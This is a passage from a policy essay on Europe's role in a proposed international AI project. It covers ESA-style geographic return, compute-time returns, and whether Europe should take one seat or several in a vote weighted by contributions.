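A coalition could admit countries outside the Union on equal terms. A CERN for AI run by the Union might leave out Switzerland, according to Swissinfo, even though Switzerland hosts CERN. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends partnerships with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. As more such partners joined, the coalition might have more to offer, but it would be harder to describe as Europe's representative.

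### Who gets the contracts?

Governments that pay for joint projects often want the money to come back to their own companies. Under ESA's geographic return rule, companies in each country receive contracts roughly in proportion to what their government contributed. The rule helps ministers defend the spending at home and is one reason governments subscribe to ESA programmes so willingly.

ESA's rule also means that the best supplier sometimes loses. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended phasing out the rule in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly warn that governments with much influence over which programmes got money might favour their own industries.

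In AI, the rule would be hard to apply even if everyone wanted it. Under the think tank's plan, about €25 billion of the €30–35 billion would go to data centres, and much of that would buy chips from Nvidia or another American designer. No contract rule could return the money spent on those chips to Poland or Italy. Countries hosting the data centres would get construction work and some jobs, and the remaining €5–10 billion could pay for research in many places.

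Governments could instead ask for computing time in return for their money. EuroHPC already gives countries hours in proportion to what they pay, and a country without a chip industry can use those hours as easily as Germany can. In an AI project, governments could also ask for access to the models. This would be fairer than dividing construction contracts, and the project would not have to buy from a worse supplier.

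### One European seat or several?

Giving Europe several seats would let each European party contribute what it controls. France could bring its security services and Mistral's consent, the Netherlands its influence over ASML's exports, and the Union its market rules. Forethought's draft treaty gives Germany and the Netherlands separate founding seats. In the AI convention, European governments went further and asked that the Union cast one vote for each of its 27 member states.

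But the invented request applies to each party, so three European seats would require 150,000 chips, €6 billion a year and three frontier labs. Europe might be able to raise the money, but it would struggle to find three labs that the other partners wanted.

Several seats could also make Europe easier to divide. Suppose votes followed contributions, major decisions needed two-thirds of the vote, and the United States held 52%, as in Forethought's draft. If Europe held 20% in a single seat, the United States would have to win over all of Europe or find almost 15% of the vote elsewhere. If four European parties held 5% each, the United States could reach two-thirds with three of them and ignore the fourth.

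Europe could also decline a seat and instead seek guaranteed access to foreign systems, which is the approach *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* concentrates on. Access might cost much less than €14 billion, but a customer has little say over safety rules or who else may use the models. Access may be enough if Europeans mainly want AI for their hospitals and factories, but they need a seat if they want to help decide whether the project trains a more dangerous model.

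Europe could fill a single seat with a delegation of the Commission and the governments that provide the chips and money, with votes in proportion to their contributions. EuroHPC's members already vote this way on tenders for individual machines, where a decision needs 75% of the votes. The delegation would also need a rule for urgent cases, because the other partners would not stop a training run while the Europeans looked for a majority.
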